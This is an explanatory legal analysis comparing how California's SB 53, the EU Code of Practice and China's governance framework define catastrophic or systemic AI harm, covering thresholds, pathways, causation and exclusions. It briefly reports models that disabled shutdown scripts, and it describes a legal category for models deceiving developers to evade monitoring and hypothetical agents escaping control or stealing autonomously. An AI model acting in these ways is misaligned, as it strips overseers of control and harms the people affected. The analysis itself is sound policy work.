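# Which harms count as catastrophic or systemic under Californian, EU and Chinese frontier AI rules

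## Why frontier AI rules must say which harms count

Frontier AI rules are laws, codes and official guidance for the most capable general-purpose AI models. One such model can write software, explain chemistry and carry out tasks on the web, so the harm it might contribute to ranges from a minor inconvenience to an epidemic. No government regulates that whole range in one text. Each text defines, or at least lists, the harms it covers, and California, the European Union and China have made different choices.

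A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Lawmakers usually identify it by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. California sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning. The EU presumes that a model poses a large-scale risk from 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of that, but a developer can rebut this by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, as Maldonado notes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

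Training compute is easy to measure but is only loosely related to danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the large developers' industry body, recommends it as an initial filter at best, because better algorithms let developers build dangerous systems with less compute. For example, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵. Until California lowers its 10²⁶ threshold, a very capable model can fall outside the state's rules before anyone has considered which harms it might cause.

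### Three texts, three kinds of legal force

California's SB 53 is a statute. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. The EU's Code of Practice, released on July 10, 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which binds developers whether or not they sign the Code. Of the Code's three chapters, only the one on safety and security is relevant here. China's AI Safety Governance Framework is non-binding guidance. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, working under the internet regulator, released the third version on September 14, 2026.

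A developer that breaks SB 53 faces fines of up to $1 million per violation. Departing from its own published safety framework counts as a violation, according to the explainer *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. In Europe, the incentive to sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a "presumption of conformity". Regulators assume that a developer following the Code complies with the EU AI Act, which spares the developer paperwork and uncertainty, according to CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University. The Code itself is more guarded, stating that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Meta declined to sign but must still meet all the Act's requirements for developers of the most advanced models, including evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports and security.

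The Chinese Framework carries no penalties, but Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, expects regulators to use it as a benchmark when they oversee AI products (interview excerpted in China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). That expectation has some basis in what followed the Framework's first version. Four months later, TC260 published a draft plan of technical standards, and some of those standards, on labeling AI-generated content, then took effect (Sheehan and Singer, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025).

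These differences matter when comparing how many harms each set of rules covers. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in the Framework's second version, far more than in SB 53. Nobody can be fined under the Framework, which makes it easier to add risks and probably explains part of the gap.

### What a definition of harm decides

Most of SB 53's duties depend on one defined term, "catastrophic risk". The statute, reproduced in the AI law database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish a framework for assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, by default every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic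 risk from models it uses internally. The statute prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, and it protects employees who report breaches of the statute or dangers that result from catastrophic risk.

The California statute sets no standard of safety. According to an analysis of an earlier draft for the California Assembly, the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The definition of those risks therefore matters more than it would in a law full of technical requirements, because it sets the subject of every document developers must produce, and they can leave out any danger it doesn't cover.

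Under the Code, a developer identifies its model's "systemic risks" (the AI Act's term), analyzes each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and starts again. Four risks must always go through this process: CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for other risks, but decides from its own analysis whether any of them go through the process. China's Framework sorts risks into flaws in the technology, harms from its use and wider effects on society, but only recommends countermeasures for each class.

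If a chatbot invents a criminal record for a private citizen, SB 53 does not require its developer to assess, mitigate or report the problem, however often it happens. The Code requires the developer to consider risks to privacy and fundamental rights, and then to judge whether this one is large enough to be systemic. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) explicitly lists the output of untrue personal information, a few lines below the poisoning of training data.

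People disagree about whether California is wrong to leave such a case out. Maldonado defends narrow definitions. She argues that discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data belong in other statutes, which govern how people use a system rather than how a company builds it, and that a frontier law covering them too would become a catch-all. This division is reasonable, but it depends on the other statutes existing and covering the harm in question, which a narrow definition in a frontier law does not ensure.

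### Four terms

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials. Much of the relevant knowledge has peaceful uses, so it is hard to keep out of a general-purpose model. Chlorine, for example, disinfects swimming pools, but armies also used it as a poison gas in the First World War.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Similarly, a driver whose cruise control ignores both the brake pedal and the off switch has lost control of the car, at any speed. The AI system does not have to be malicious or conscious. TC260 cites industry reports of models that, when told to shut down, altered or disabled the shutdown script so that they could continue their task.

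Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. A salesman manipulates a customer if he notices that she is lonely and chats warmly until she signs for a warranty she doesn't need. The Code uses the term "harmful manipulation" for this kind of conduct when it targets large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

Uplift is how much a model improves someone's ability to do a harmful thing, compared with the tools that person had before. The same expert on the telephone adds little for someone assembling a wardrobe with good printed instructions, but a great deal if the instructions are missing. Researchers measure uplift in a similar way, by giving one group a model and another only ordinary resources, then comparing how far each gets. *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's survey of developers' own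 frameworks, lists added risk over existing tools among the features that single out a risk for special treatment, along with severe and large-scale effects, a credible route to extreme harm, and damage that could be sudden or irreversible.

### Four questions for every text

A home insurance policy specifies the perils it covers, sets an amount below which it doesn't pay, requires that one of those perils caused the damage, and lists exclusions. Definitions of AI harm have much the same parts, which readers can identify by asking four questions.

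1. Which pathways are listed? A pathway is the way a model must bring about a harm for the rule to count it, such as helping someone build a weapon. Where the list is closed, harm by any other route does not count, whatever its size.
2. How severe must the harm be? The answer may be a number, an adjective or nothing at all. Numbers look firm, but legislators choose them: the Assembly's analysis of the earlier draft of SB 53 gives the line as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the enacted version counts more than fifty people killed or seriously injured and keeps the billion.
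3. How closely must the model have caused it? A model is rarely the only cause. Someone typed the request, someone else sold the equipment, and a third person left the door unlocked. SB 53 requires that the model "materially contribute" to the harm, and the Code speaks of "enabling" an attack.
4. What is excluded? Some exclusions follow from the idea of uplift, like SB 53's exception for information that is already public in much the same form. Others are political. According to a later California Assembly analysis, amendments also exempted lawful activity of the federal government.

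A low severity threshold may make little difference if a rule strictly limits how the harm must come about. Suppose an engineer relies on a frontier model to calculate the load on a bridge, the model gets it wrong, and the bridge collapses and kills two hundred people. The death toll is several times California's severity threshold. But the model did not help build a weapon, commit a crime on its own or escape anyone's control, so the collapse fits none of the statute's pathways. The Code sets no minimum death toll, and it lists major accidents among the risks a developer has to consider.

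### Outcomes and capabilities

A rule can define harm by its outcome, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money, or by the model's capability, meaning what the model can do or help someone do. For a model that knows a lot of chemistry, an outcome test is whether its help could lead to a chemical release that kills more than fifty people. Applying that test requires judgments about the world outside the model, including who wants such a weapon, what materials they can get and how the police would respond. A capability test is whether the model can guide a person with modest training through making the chemical agent, which can be checked in a laboratory before the model is released.

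*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which state directly how much risk is too much by combining the size of a harm with its probability. It concludes that risk thresholds are more principled but capability thresholds are easier to evaluate.

Aviation has a working risk threshold that covers both severity and likelihood. The US Federal Aviation Administration caps the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight hour. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the OECD's account of a session at the AI Action Summit, some participants doubted that anyone could set a similar figure for frontier AI, because the systems keep changing, are general-purpose and have little accident history. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also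 new when discussion of its thresholds began. California's SB 53 sets a number for the severity of the harm but not for its likelihood, which need only be "foreseeable and material".

The Frontier Model Forum concedes that capability tests can miss how people will use a system after release, which can lead developers to misjudge its effect on society. Capability thresholds are still the most common kind in developers' frameworks, mainly because companies can already measure capabilities.

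In practice the two approaches mix. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by outcome, but it also requires large developers to set thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose such a risk. (The bill once defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, but amendments folded that definition into "catastrophic risk".) Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also moves from outcomes to capabilities. Meta names a catastrophic outcome, works out threat scenarios that could produce it, and identifies the capabilities each scenario would need. It sets its thresholds for weapons by how much uplift the model gives. The Code's entry on CBRN focuses on capability, covering models that significantly lower "the barriers to entry" for malicious actors, and doesn't specify a number of victims. TC260's entry on cyberattacks likewise treats the spread of the ability to attack as a risk in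 itself.

The choice of which harms count matters most when something goes wrong but nobody is hurt. Under SB 53, the theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces, in effect the model itself) or a loss of control is a reportable incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. According to the Assembly's later analysis, the bill was amended so that certain categories of incident cover only events that "actually result in harm". One category does not require death or injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The Code, by contrast, requires developers who sign it to take "near misses" into account when they identify their models' risks.

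## California's threshold: more than fifty people or one billion dollars in a single incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to harm above either of two thresholds: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion (Business and Professions Code, section 22757.11). The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carries out a cyberattack or one of a few listed crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

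California's definition covers the risk of harm, so it can apply before anyone has been harmed. Before releasing a model, a developer asks whether the model could foreseeably contribute to a single incident that crosses the fifty-person or billion-dollar threshold.

### Counting people and dollars

The law requires more than 50 victims, so 50 deaths with no serious injuries would not meet the threshold. Serious injuries count the same as deaths, so an event that puts 51 people in intensive care qualifies even if none of them die. Deaths and injuries also seem to be added together, because the natural reading is that each of the 51 must be either dead or seriously injured. Summaries of the bill often leave out injuries. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis dated September 11, shortens the threshold in its synopsis to "more than 50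 deaths or $1 billion in damage". The victims can be anywhere, as nothing in the definition ties them to California.

The statute doesn't define "serious injury". Its incident-reporting rules use the terms "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury", but its definition of catastrophic risk uses neither "bodily" nor "physical", so a lawyer could argue that severe psychological injury counts too. The committee illustrates the definition with pathogens and malware, which gives that argument little support.

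"Property" means tangible or intangible property, so stolen funds can count as well as wrecked buildings. A separate section excludes losses in the value of equity. If a model acting on its own broke into a listed company and ruined equipment and files worth $300 million, and the company's shares then lost $5 billion in value, only the $300 million would count. It is less clear whether hospital bills, lost wages and lost sales count, because they are not obviously damage to property. The statute also has no rule for valuing a loss.

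SB 53 does not adjust its $1 billion threshold for inflation. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, the threshold in ten years will be worth about $744 million in today's money.

The table below assumes that one incident caused all the harm and that the model's part in it fits one of the pathways.

| Harm from one incident | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|
| 50 people killed | No |
| 51 people seriously injured, none killed | Yes |
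| 20 people killed and 31 seriously injured | Yes, on the natural reading |
| Exactly $1 billion stolen, nobody hurt | No |
| $1.1 billion stolen, nobody hurt | Yes |
| 40 people killed and $900 million in damage | No |
| $300 million in damage and a $5 billion fall in share value | No |

An incident that caused forty deaths and $900 million in damage would not be catastrophic under the statute, because it does not combine casualties with damage.

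### What makes an incident single

The statute also leaves "single incident" undefined, and in some cases the phrase matters more than the numbers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reads it as covering deaths and injuries as well as property damage, although its position directly after the word "property" could suggest that it applies only to the dollar threshold. The committee's reading must be right, because the list of pathways is attached to the same phrase and would otherwise not apply to deaths at all.

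A single incident can still cause harm slowly. If someone releases a pathogen in an airport, the disease may take weeks to make 51 people seriously ill, but every case comes from the same release. Theft is harder to classify. If an autonomous agent steals $150 million from each of ten banks in one night, the total is $1.5 billion. The statute has no test for deciding whether this is one incident, because one agent carried out one plan, or ten, because the agent broke into ten separate systems.

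An earlier draft of the bill would probably have settled the bank case. The committee's July 2025 analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), says that draft counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". By September the bill counted only harm from a single incident, which also excludes most harm that builds up from many small events.

### The three pathways

In the weapons pathway, a person can commit the harmful act with the model as adviser. The model has to provide "expert-level assistance", which is also undefined, but help with either creating or releasing the weapon is enough. The pathway doesn't cover conventional explosives. If a man builds a truck bomb with a model's help and kills 80 people, the death toll exceeds the threshold, but the incident doesn't qualify because the bomb isn't a CBRN weapon and the model didn't act on its own. A radiological device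 that contaminates a port could qualify through property damage alone.

Cyberattacks and crimes count only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The listed crimes are murder, assault, extortion and theft, including theft by false pretense (tricking an owner into handing something over). The test is whether the conduct would be a crime if a human had committed it.

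Murder in California requires malice, so a person who kills by honest mistake has not committed it. By the same logic, an autonomous system that kills 51 people through a plain error might not fit the pathway. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) summarizes a version of California's previous frontier AI bill that addressed this problem by assuming a human "with the requisite mental state". SB 53 has no equivalent wording. The problem doesn't arise for cyberattacks, which the statute lists separately from the crimes but doesn't define.

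The third pathway requires no weapon or crime, only that the model evade the control of its developer or user. If it does, a derailed train or a poisoned water supply can count as readily as a theft, provided the harm is large enough. Evasion therefore covers the widest range of harms of any pathway, though its scope in practice depends on what "evading" means. The word suggests that the model acts to escape control, so a system that stops responding to commands has arguably not evaded anyone. However, the California Legislature listed loss of control among its concerns in the bill's opening findings, which refer to dangers from "both malicious uses and malfunctions". This favors interpreting "evading" to include malfunctions.

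### From one hundred people to fifty

SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener wrote a year before SB 53, set its damage threshold at $500 million rather than $1 billion. An early version, which the Senate Judiciary Committee summarized, already applied the $500 million figure to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and to models that autonomously engaged in criminal conduct. For CBRN weapons, that version used the vaguer test of "mass casualties" instead of a specific number of victims.

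The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that both houses passed, called the covered outcomes "critical harm". It kept the $500 million threshold, adjusted it each year for inflation, and let mass casualties count for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes as well, but it did not say how many casualties that meant. Its list of pathways was open because it included "other grave harms" of comparable severity. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The objections that the Assembly committee later quoted from his veto message concern the bill's focus on the largest models and its lack of attention to where people use them, not how severe a harm had to be.

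SB 53 replaced "mass casualties" with a count, which lawmakers halved between the July 2025 text and the text of September 5.

| Text | People | Money | Counted over | Role of the model in a cyberattack | Other autonomous crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (2024) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | For cyberattacks, one attack or a series | Attacks critical infrastructure, or gives precise instructions for doing so | Any Penal Code crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence |
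| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | An incident, scheme or course of conduct | Attacks or assists | Extortion, theft, serious or violent felonies |
| SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | A single incident | Attacks without meaningful human oversight | Murder, assault, extortion, theft |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2026 text | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | A single incident | Attacks without meaningful human oversight | Murder, assault, extortion, theft |

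Halving the casualty threshold widened the definition, but most of the other changes between July and September narrowed it. The July text could cover a cyberattack in which a model merely helped a human hacker, while the enacted September text requires the model to carry out the attack more or less alone. For the other crimes, the July text required only "limited human intervention", while the enacted text requires that there be no meaningful human oversight. For a developer assessing its model, these changes probably outweigh the lower threshold. If a criminal group attacked a power grid with a model's help, the attack could kill a thousand people and still fall outside the enacted definition.

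SB 1047's threshold also had heavier consequences. Under that bill, a developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whereas SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. SB 53 sets a higher dollar threshold even though it demands less of developers. Damage of $600 million from a model's attack on a water system would have been critical harm under the 2024 bill but is not enough under the enacted SB 53.

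New York has since adopted California's definition almost word for word. Its legislature passed a different version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then threatened to replace the whole text with California's law or veto it, according to *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. The compromise text, the New York Legislature's *A. 9449*, has the same two figures, single-incident rule and three pathways as California's law. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Because New York adopted the figures of fifty people and a billion dollars as part of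 a political settlement, their use in two large states is weak evidence that they are the right ones.

California and New York differ in which parts of their laws officials can recommend changing. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This mandate does not cover the harm definition, so any change to the fifty-person or one-billion-dollar threshold has to start with the legislature. New York's new AI office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, may recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act in the annual reports it will publish from 2028.

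### Reasons for the pathways, none for the figures

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection traces the pathways to the advice of a group of experts on frontier AI policy, which Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. The group advised lawmakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. The committee argues that each pathway is a capability that once required expert knowledge. A search engine can lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine that information and guide the person through making one. A large cyberattack used to need a skilled programmer, but a model can now write the malware and find the weak points itself.

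This argument works well for weapons and hacking but less well for the rest of the list, since assault and theft have never required expertise. For those harms, the committee's second argument is that models can act with little or no human prompting, and so can commit crimes or escape control in ways that earlier technology could not. This concern about autonomy rather than knowledge explains why the enacted law counts crimes only when they occur without human oversight, but sets no such condition for weapons.

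The figures get much less attention. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that the "high threshold" would capture "only the most dire situations". That is a reason to choose a large number, but it supports 50, 100 or 500 equally well. The September analysis drops the remark and changes the earlier 100 to 50 without explanation. It presents the main amendments since July as ways the bill was narrowed to satisfy opponents, and a lower death toll doesn't fit that list because it broadens the bill. The committee's 2024 account of SB 1047 doesn't explain the $500 million figure either. It only calls a ban on release in cases of mass casualties or massive economic damage "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect.

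The two figures don't seem to be based on a common scale. When the legislature lowered the threshold from 100 people to 50 but kept the $1 billion figure, it doubled the property damage that the law treats as equivalent to one victim, from $10 million to $20 million. Nothing in the committee's discussion indicates that anyone intended this.

The exact number matters more after a disaster than before a release. Before a release, a developer can hardly tell a model that might help kill 45 people from one that might help kill 60, because estimates of the harm from an epidemic or spreading malware are far too rough. A model that could help with one such attack could probably also help with a larger one. After a disaster, officials can count the victims, and the difference between 50 and 51 determines whether the incident crosses the threshold.

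The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations complained in a joint letter that the bill's whistleblower provisions relied on "inherently subjective" terms, and asked for a bright-line threshold for when an employee should report a developer's activities. They may have found the bill's two precise figures insufficient because an employee deciding whether to report has to judge whether a future event could exceed them, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

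### When one injury is enough

SB 53 also defines a "critical safety incident", which has a much lower threshold. A frontier developer must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

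A developer must report stolen weights or loss of control if the incident causes a death or bodily injury. One victim is enough, and the injury doesn't have to be serious. If an agent that no longer responds to its operators shuts down a hospital's ventilation and one patient is hurt, the developer has to report it, even though the harm is far below the threshold of more than fifty people.

For property damage, the threshold is again one billion dollars. Suppose the same agent evades its operators' control and destroys $900 million worth of equipment. If nobody is injured, the damage is too small for a catastrophic risk, and the developer doesn't have to report the incident unless the model also deceived it in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. At $1.1 billion, the developer would have to report it, because the definition also covers "harm resulting from the materialization of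 a catastrophic risk".

That last phrase can be read in two ways. A group might use a model's expert-level help to make a nerve agent, release it in a station and kill six people. Before the attack, the risk was that far more than 50 people might die. On one reading, that risk materialized and six deaths resulted, so the attack is reportable. On a narrower reading, it is not reportable, because a catastrophic risk materializes only when the harm passes the threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection seems to favor the wider reading. Its example of a critical incident is a developer's discovery that its model "helped develop a bioweapon", with no mention of victims. But that example goes further than the enacted words, which require some harm.

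Earlier texts covered more events in which nobody was hurt. The July 2025 version of SB 53 counted any theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident, and counted a loss of control if it damaged property. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft or escape of a model's weights if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The enacted SB 53 keeps this test of increased risk only for models that deceive their developers. The older versions would be more useful to a state that wants early warning of disasters, because it could learn that a dangerous model's weights had been stolen before the thief used them.

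SB 53's whistleblower provisions, which are in the state's Labor Code, define "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" slightly differently from the rest of the law. They refer to "foundation models", a term with no minimum amount of training compute, so they also cover a frontier developer's smaller models. They also count the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident if it leads to property damage of any amount. The protection is narrower in one respect, because it covers certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. A model that might steal $2 billion without hurting anybody would pose a catastrophic risk, but an employee who reported it could have trouble showing a danger to health or safety, and might have to show instead that the developer had broken SB 53's other rules.

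## What California leaves out: exclusions and limits on causation

A harm can meet the fifty-person or billion-dollar threshold, fit one of the three pathways and still fall outside SB 53. The statute covers only a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's conduct will "materially contribute" to the harm. It also expressly excludes three kinds of case and limits what counts as property damage.

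The statute defines only one of these terms, "property", and no state agency has the power to define the others by regulation. Under the text in AGORA, the Office of Emergency Services may adopt rules only to recognize equivalent federal reporting standards. Judges will therefore have to interpret the terms if the Attorney General sues a developer for a penalty or an employee sues over retaliation. California's courts don't seem to have ruled on any of the terms yet, so for now every reading rests on the statute's wording, its drafting history and the way courts treat similar terms elsewhere.

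### A foreseeable and material risk

In tort law, which governs compensation for injuries, foreseeability usually depends on what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected, regardless of what the defendant actually expected. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the 2024 bill, describes the ordinary rule that people who fail to take reasonable care may have to pay for the foreseeable harm they cause.

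If judges carry this over to SB 53, a developer can't make a risk unforeseeable by declining to test for it. Terrorist misuse is plainly foreseeable, since the legislature's findings mention biological attacks. A model that escapes control by a method nobody has seen before is a harder case, but once the first developer affected publishes an account, every other developer can foresee the same failure.

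The statute does not define "material" as a specific probability. The threshold must be much lower than 50 percent, the "more likely than not" standard for proving the cause of an injury in a civil trial, because no sane developer would release a model that it expected to contribute to mass death. The legislature found that safety depends on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", which supports a lower threshold for larger harms. A yearly chance of one in 10,000 that an attack kills a million people means an average of 100 deaths a year, which is hard to call immaterial. The same chance of an attack that kills 60 means an average of 0.006 deaths a year, which a court could reasonably find immaterial.

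### What it takes to contribute materially

"Materially contribute" is closest to "substantial factor", California's usual test of causation in tort. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), the standard instruction for civil juries, describes a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would regard as having contributed to the harm. It must be "more than a remote or trivial factor" but need not be the only cause. The notes to the instruction quote a California Supreme Court decision under which even "a very minor force that does cause harm" is enough. The criminal instruction, Justia's *CALCRIM No. 240. Causation*, uses almost the same test. By that standard, a model that supplied one missing step to a poisoner would have contributed, even if the poisoner did everything else.

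The civil instruction has an optional last sentence that could help developers a great deal. Under it, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without that conduct. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test, and *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* expected judges to apply it to AI by asking whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. If three companies offer equally helpful models, each can argue that the attacker would have used another company's model instead. California courts drop the but-for test when several independent forces operate at the same time and each would have caused the harm alone. That exception doesn't clearly apply here, because a rival's chatbot that the attacker never opened was not operating.

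SB 53's wording gives judges some grounds for rejecting this defense. The 2024 bill covered harms that a model "caused or materially enabled", whereas SB 53 requires only a contribution, and people can contribute to things that would have happened without them. The fifth person who helps push a stalled car contributes even if four could have managed. The exclusion for public information also applies only when the information is available from a source other than a foundation model. It would be odd if developers could use a rival's model as a complete defense under the general test of causation when they cannot rely on one for this exclusion.

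California's asbestos cases offer another parallel. Medical science often can't establish which company's fibers caused a particular cancer, so the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 435. Causation for Asbestos-Related Cancer Claims* (2025) lets a plaintiff prove causation by showing that exposure was a substantial factor contributing to the *risk* of cancer. This test is closer to a statute about risk than the ordinary causation instruction is, but courts devised it for one disease with an unusual problem of proof and may not want to extend it.

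The contribution must come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's summary, shortens this to a contribution by the model itself, which omits the developer's conduct. Under the full wording, a developer that stores its weights carelessly may contribute to harm a thief later causes with them.

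Causation is harder to judge when someone else has modified the model. If someone strips the safeguards from a freely downloadable model and uses it in an attack, the original developer's decision to release it contributed to the harm in the everyday sense. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations asked lawmakers to exempt developers from duties over models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified. The enacted law has no such exemption. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post by a critic of the bill, raised the same problem about transparency reports and noted that the original developer may not know who changed an open model.

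None of these tort rules binds a court applying SB 53. A tort jury looks back at an injury to decide who pays, while SB 53 mainly concerns what a developer must predict and disclose. Who benefits from the vagueness of "materially contribute" also depends on the dispute. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer with a narrow but defensible reading of the phrase has some protection. Failing to report a critical safety incident has no equivalent defense. *More on SB 53* argues that vague terms favor the employee in whistleblower cases, because the employee needs only "reasonable cause" to obtain a quick court order.

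### Information that is already public

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 had no exclusions. Lawmakers added three in September, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists them among changes made "to address opposition concerns". Earlier versions of two of the three exclusions appeared in the 2024 bill.

The exclusion for public information removes risks that come from what a frontier model tells its users, if the public can already get the same information "in a substantially similar form" from a source that isn't a foundation model. This follows from the idea of marginal risk in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the report of Newsom's expert group. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes the purpose of the 2024 version more bluntly, as keeping out material that is "easily googleable". The exclusion clearly applies if a user asks how anthrax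 spreads and the model repeats what a public health agency has on its website.

AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces a version of the 2024 bill that excluded information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person". The LessWrong post *my takes on sb 1047* pointed out that a developer could therefore be responsible for public information that an ordinary person couldn't access. SB 53 widens the exclusion by dropping the reference to an ordinary person, so an article in a specialist journal now seems to count as public even if few people could find it. But SB 53 also narrows the exclusion by requiring that the information be available in a substantially similar form, and by no longer letting a developer point to a smaller AI model as the other source. Text that a chatbot wrote and a person then posted on a web page might or might not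 be excluded, depending on whether the "source" is the page or the chatbot.

### Thirty papers and one explanation

Suppose thirty research papers, published over forty years in several languages, each contain one fact about a dangerous pathogen, and no single paper would be much use to an attacker. A person with no training asks a frontier model about the pathogen. The model collects the thirty facts, drops the ones that later work corrected, and arranges the rest into an explanation a beginner can follow. Every fact in the explanation was already public, but was the explanation itself public "in a substantially similar form"?

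The developer's lawyer would argue that the exclusion applies because it concerns information, and the model added none. A patient reader could have found all of it using a library and some dictionaries, and the word "substantially" allows for differences in arrangement. The lawyer would add that it doesn't matter that a beginner couldn't have done this work, because lawmakers removed the ordinary person from the test.

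The state's lawyer would start with the word "form". If it were enough that each fact was public somewhere, the phrase "in a substantially similar form" would add nothing, and courts normally avoid readings that leave part of a statute with no effect. The form here is a single ordered explanation, which nobody had published. The legislative history also supports this reading, because the committee used this kind of synthesis to distinguish frontier models from search engines. Its example goes further than this one, though, since it ends with the manufacture of "a previously unknown pathogen" and not an account of a known one.

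The state probably has the better argument, so the exclusion would not cover the explanation. Small changes to the facts could reverse that:

- A published review article already contains 28 of the 30 facts in much the same order. The exclusion probably applies, because the model has done little more than paraphrase it.
- The model translates that review article into English. The exclusion probably still applies, even though a reader who knows only English gains a lot.
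- The user comes back with his own mistakes, and the model corrects them one by one. The exclusion probably doesn't apply, because no public source contains advice about his particular errors.

An explanation outside the exclusion counts as a catastrophic risk only if it also provides expert-level help and contributes materially to a large enough incident. A beginner given thirty facts may still be far from being able to build a weapon. An uplift trial can provide evidence on this, and it measures much the same difference that the exclusion depends on.

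### The federal government

The law also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". The 2024 bill had no similar exclusion. The committee's only stated reason is a general wish to meet opponents' concerns, but the exclusion is probably meant to keep California out of military and intelligence work, where a state has little authority. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* quotes a separate clause under which the law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal entity.

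If the US military lawfully used a model to disable an enemy's power grid, the exclusion would cover the damage, however large. It would not cover the same operation by a foreign army, or the use of a model by a state agency or a city's police.

A borderline case arises if a federal laboratory loses control of a model during a lawful test and the model then wrecks computers outside the laboratory. The developer can argue that the harm arose from lawful federal activity. The better reading is probably that the government's activity was the test and the harm came from the model's escape, which would leave the risk inside the definition. Whether an activity was lawful can also be disputed for years, and a developer has to assess the risk before release, when no court has considered the question.

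### Models combined with other software

The remaining exclusion covers "harm caused by a frontier model in combination with other software", provided that the model "did not materially contribute". This seems to exclude nothing further, because the main definition already requires a material contribution. It is probably meant to reassure developers, who may worry about being held responsible for all of the many products that companies build with their models.

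A theft program that runs on its own and calls a frontier model only to format the dates in its log files is clearly excluded. The date formatting is trivial, and the program would steal just as much without it.

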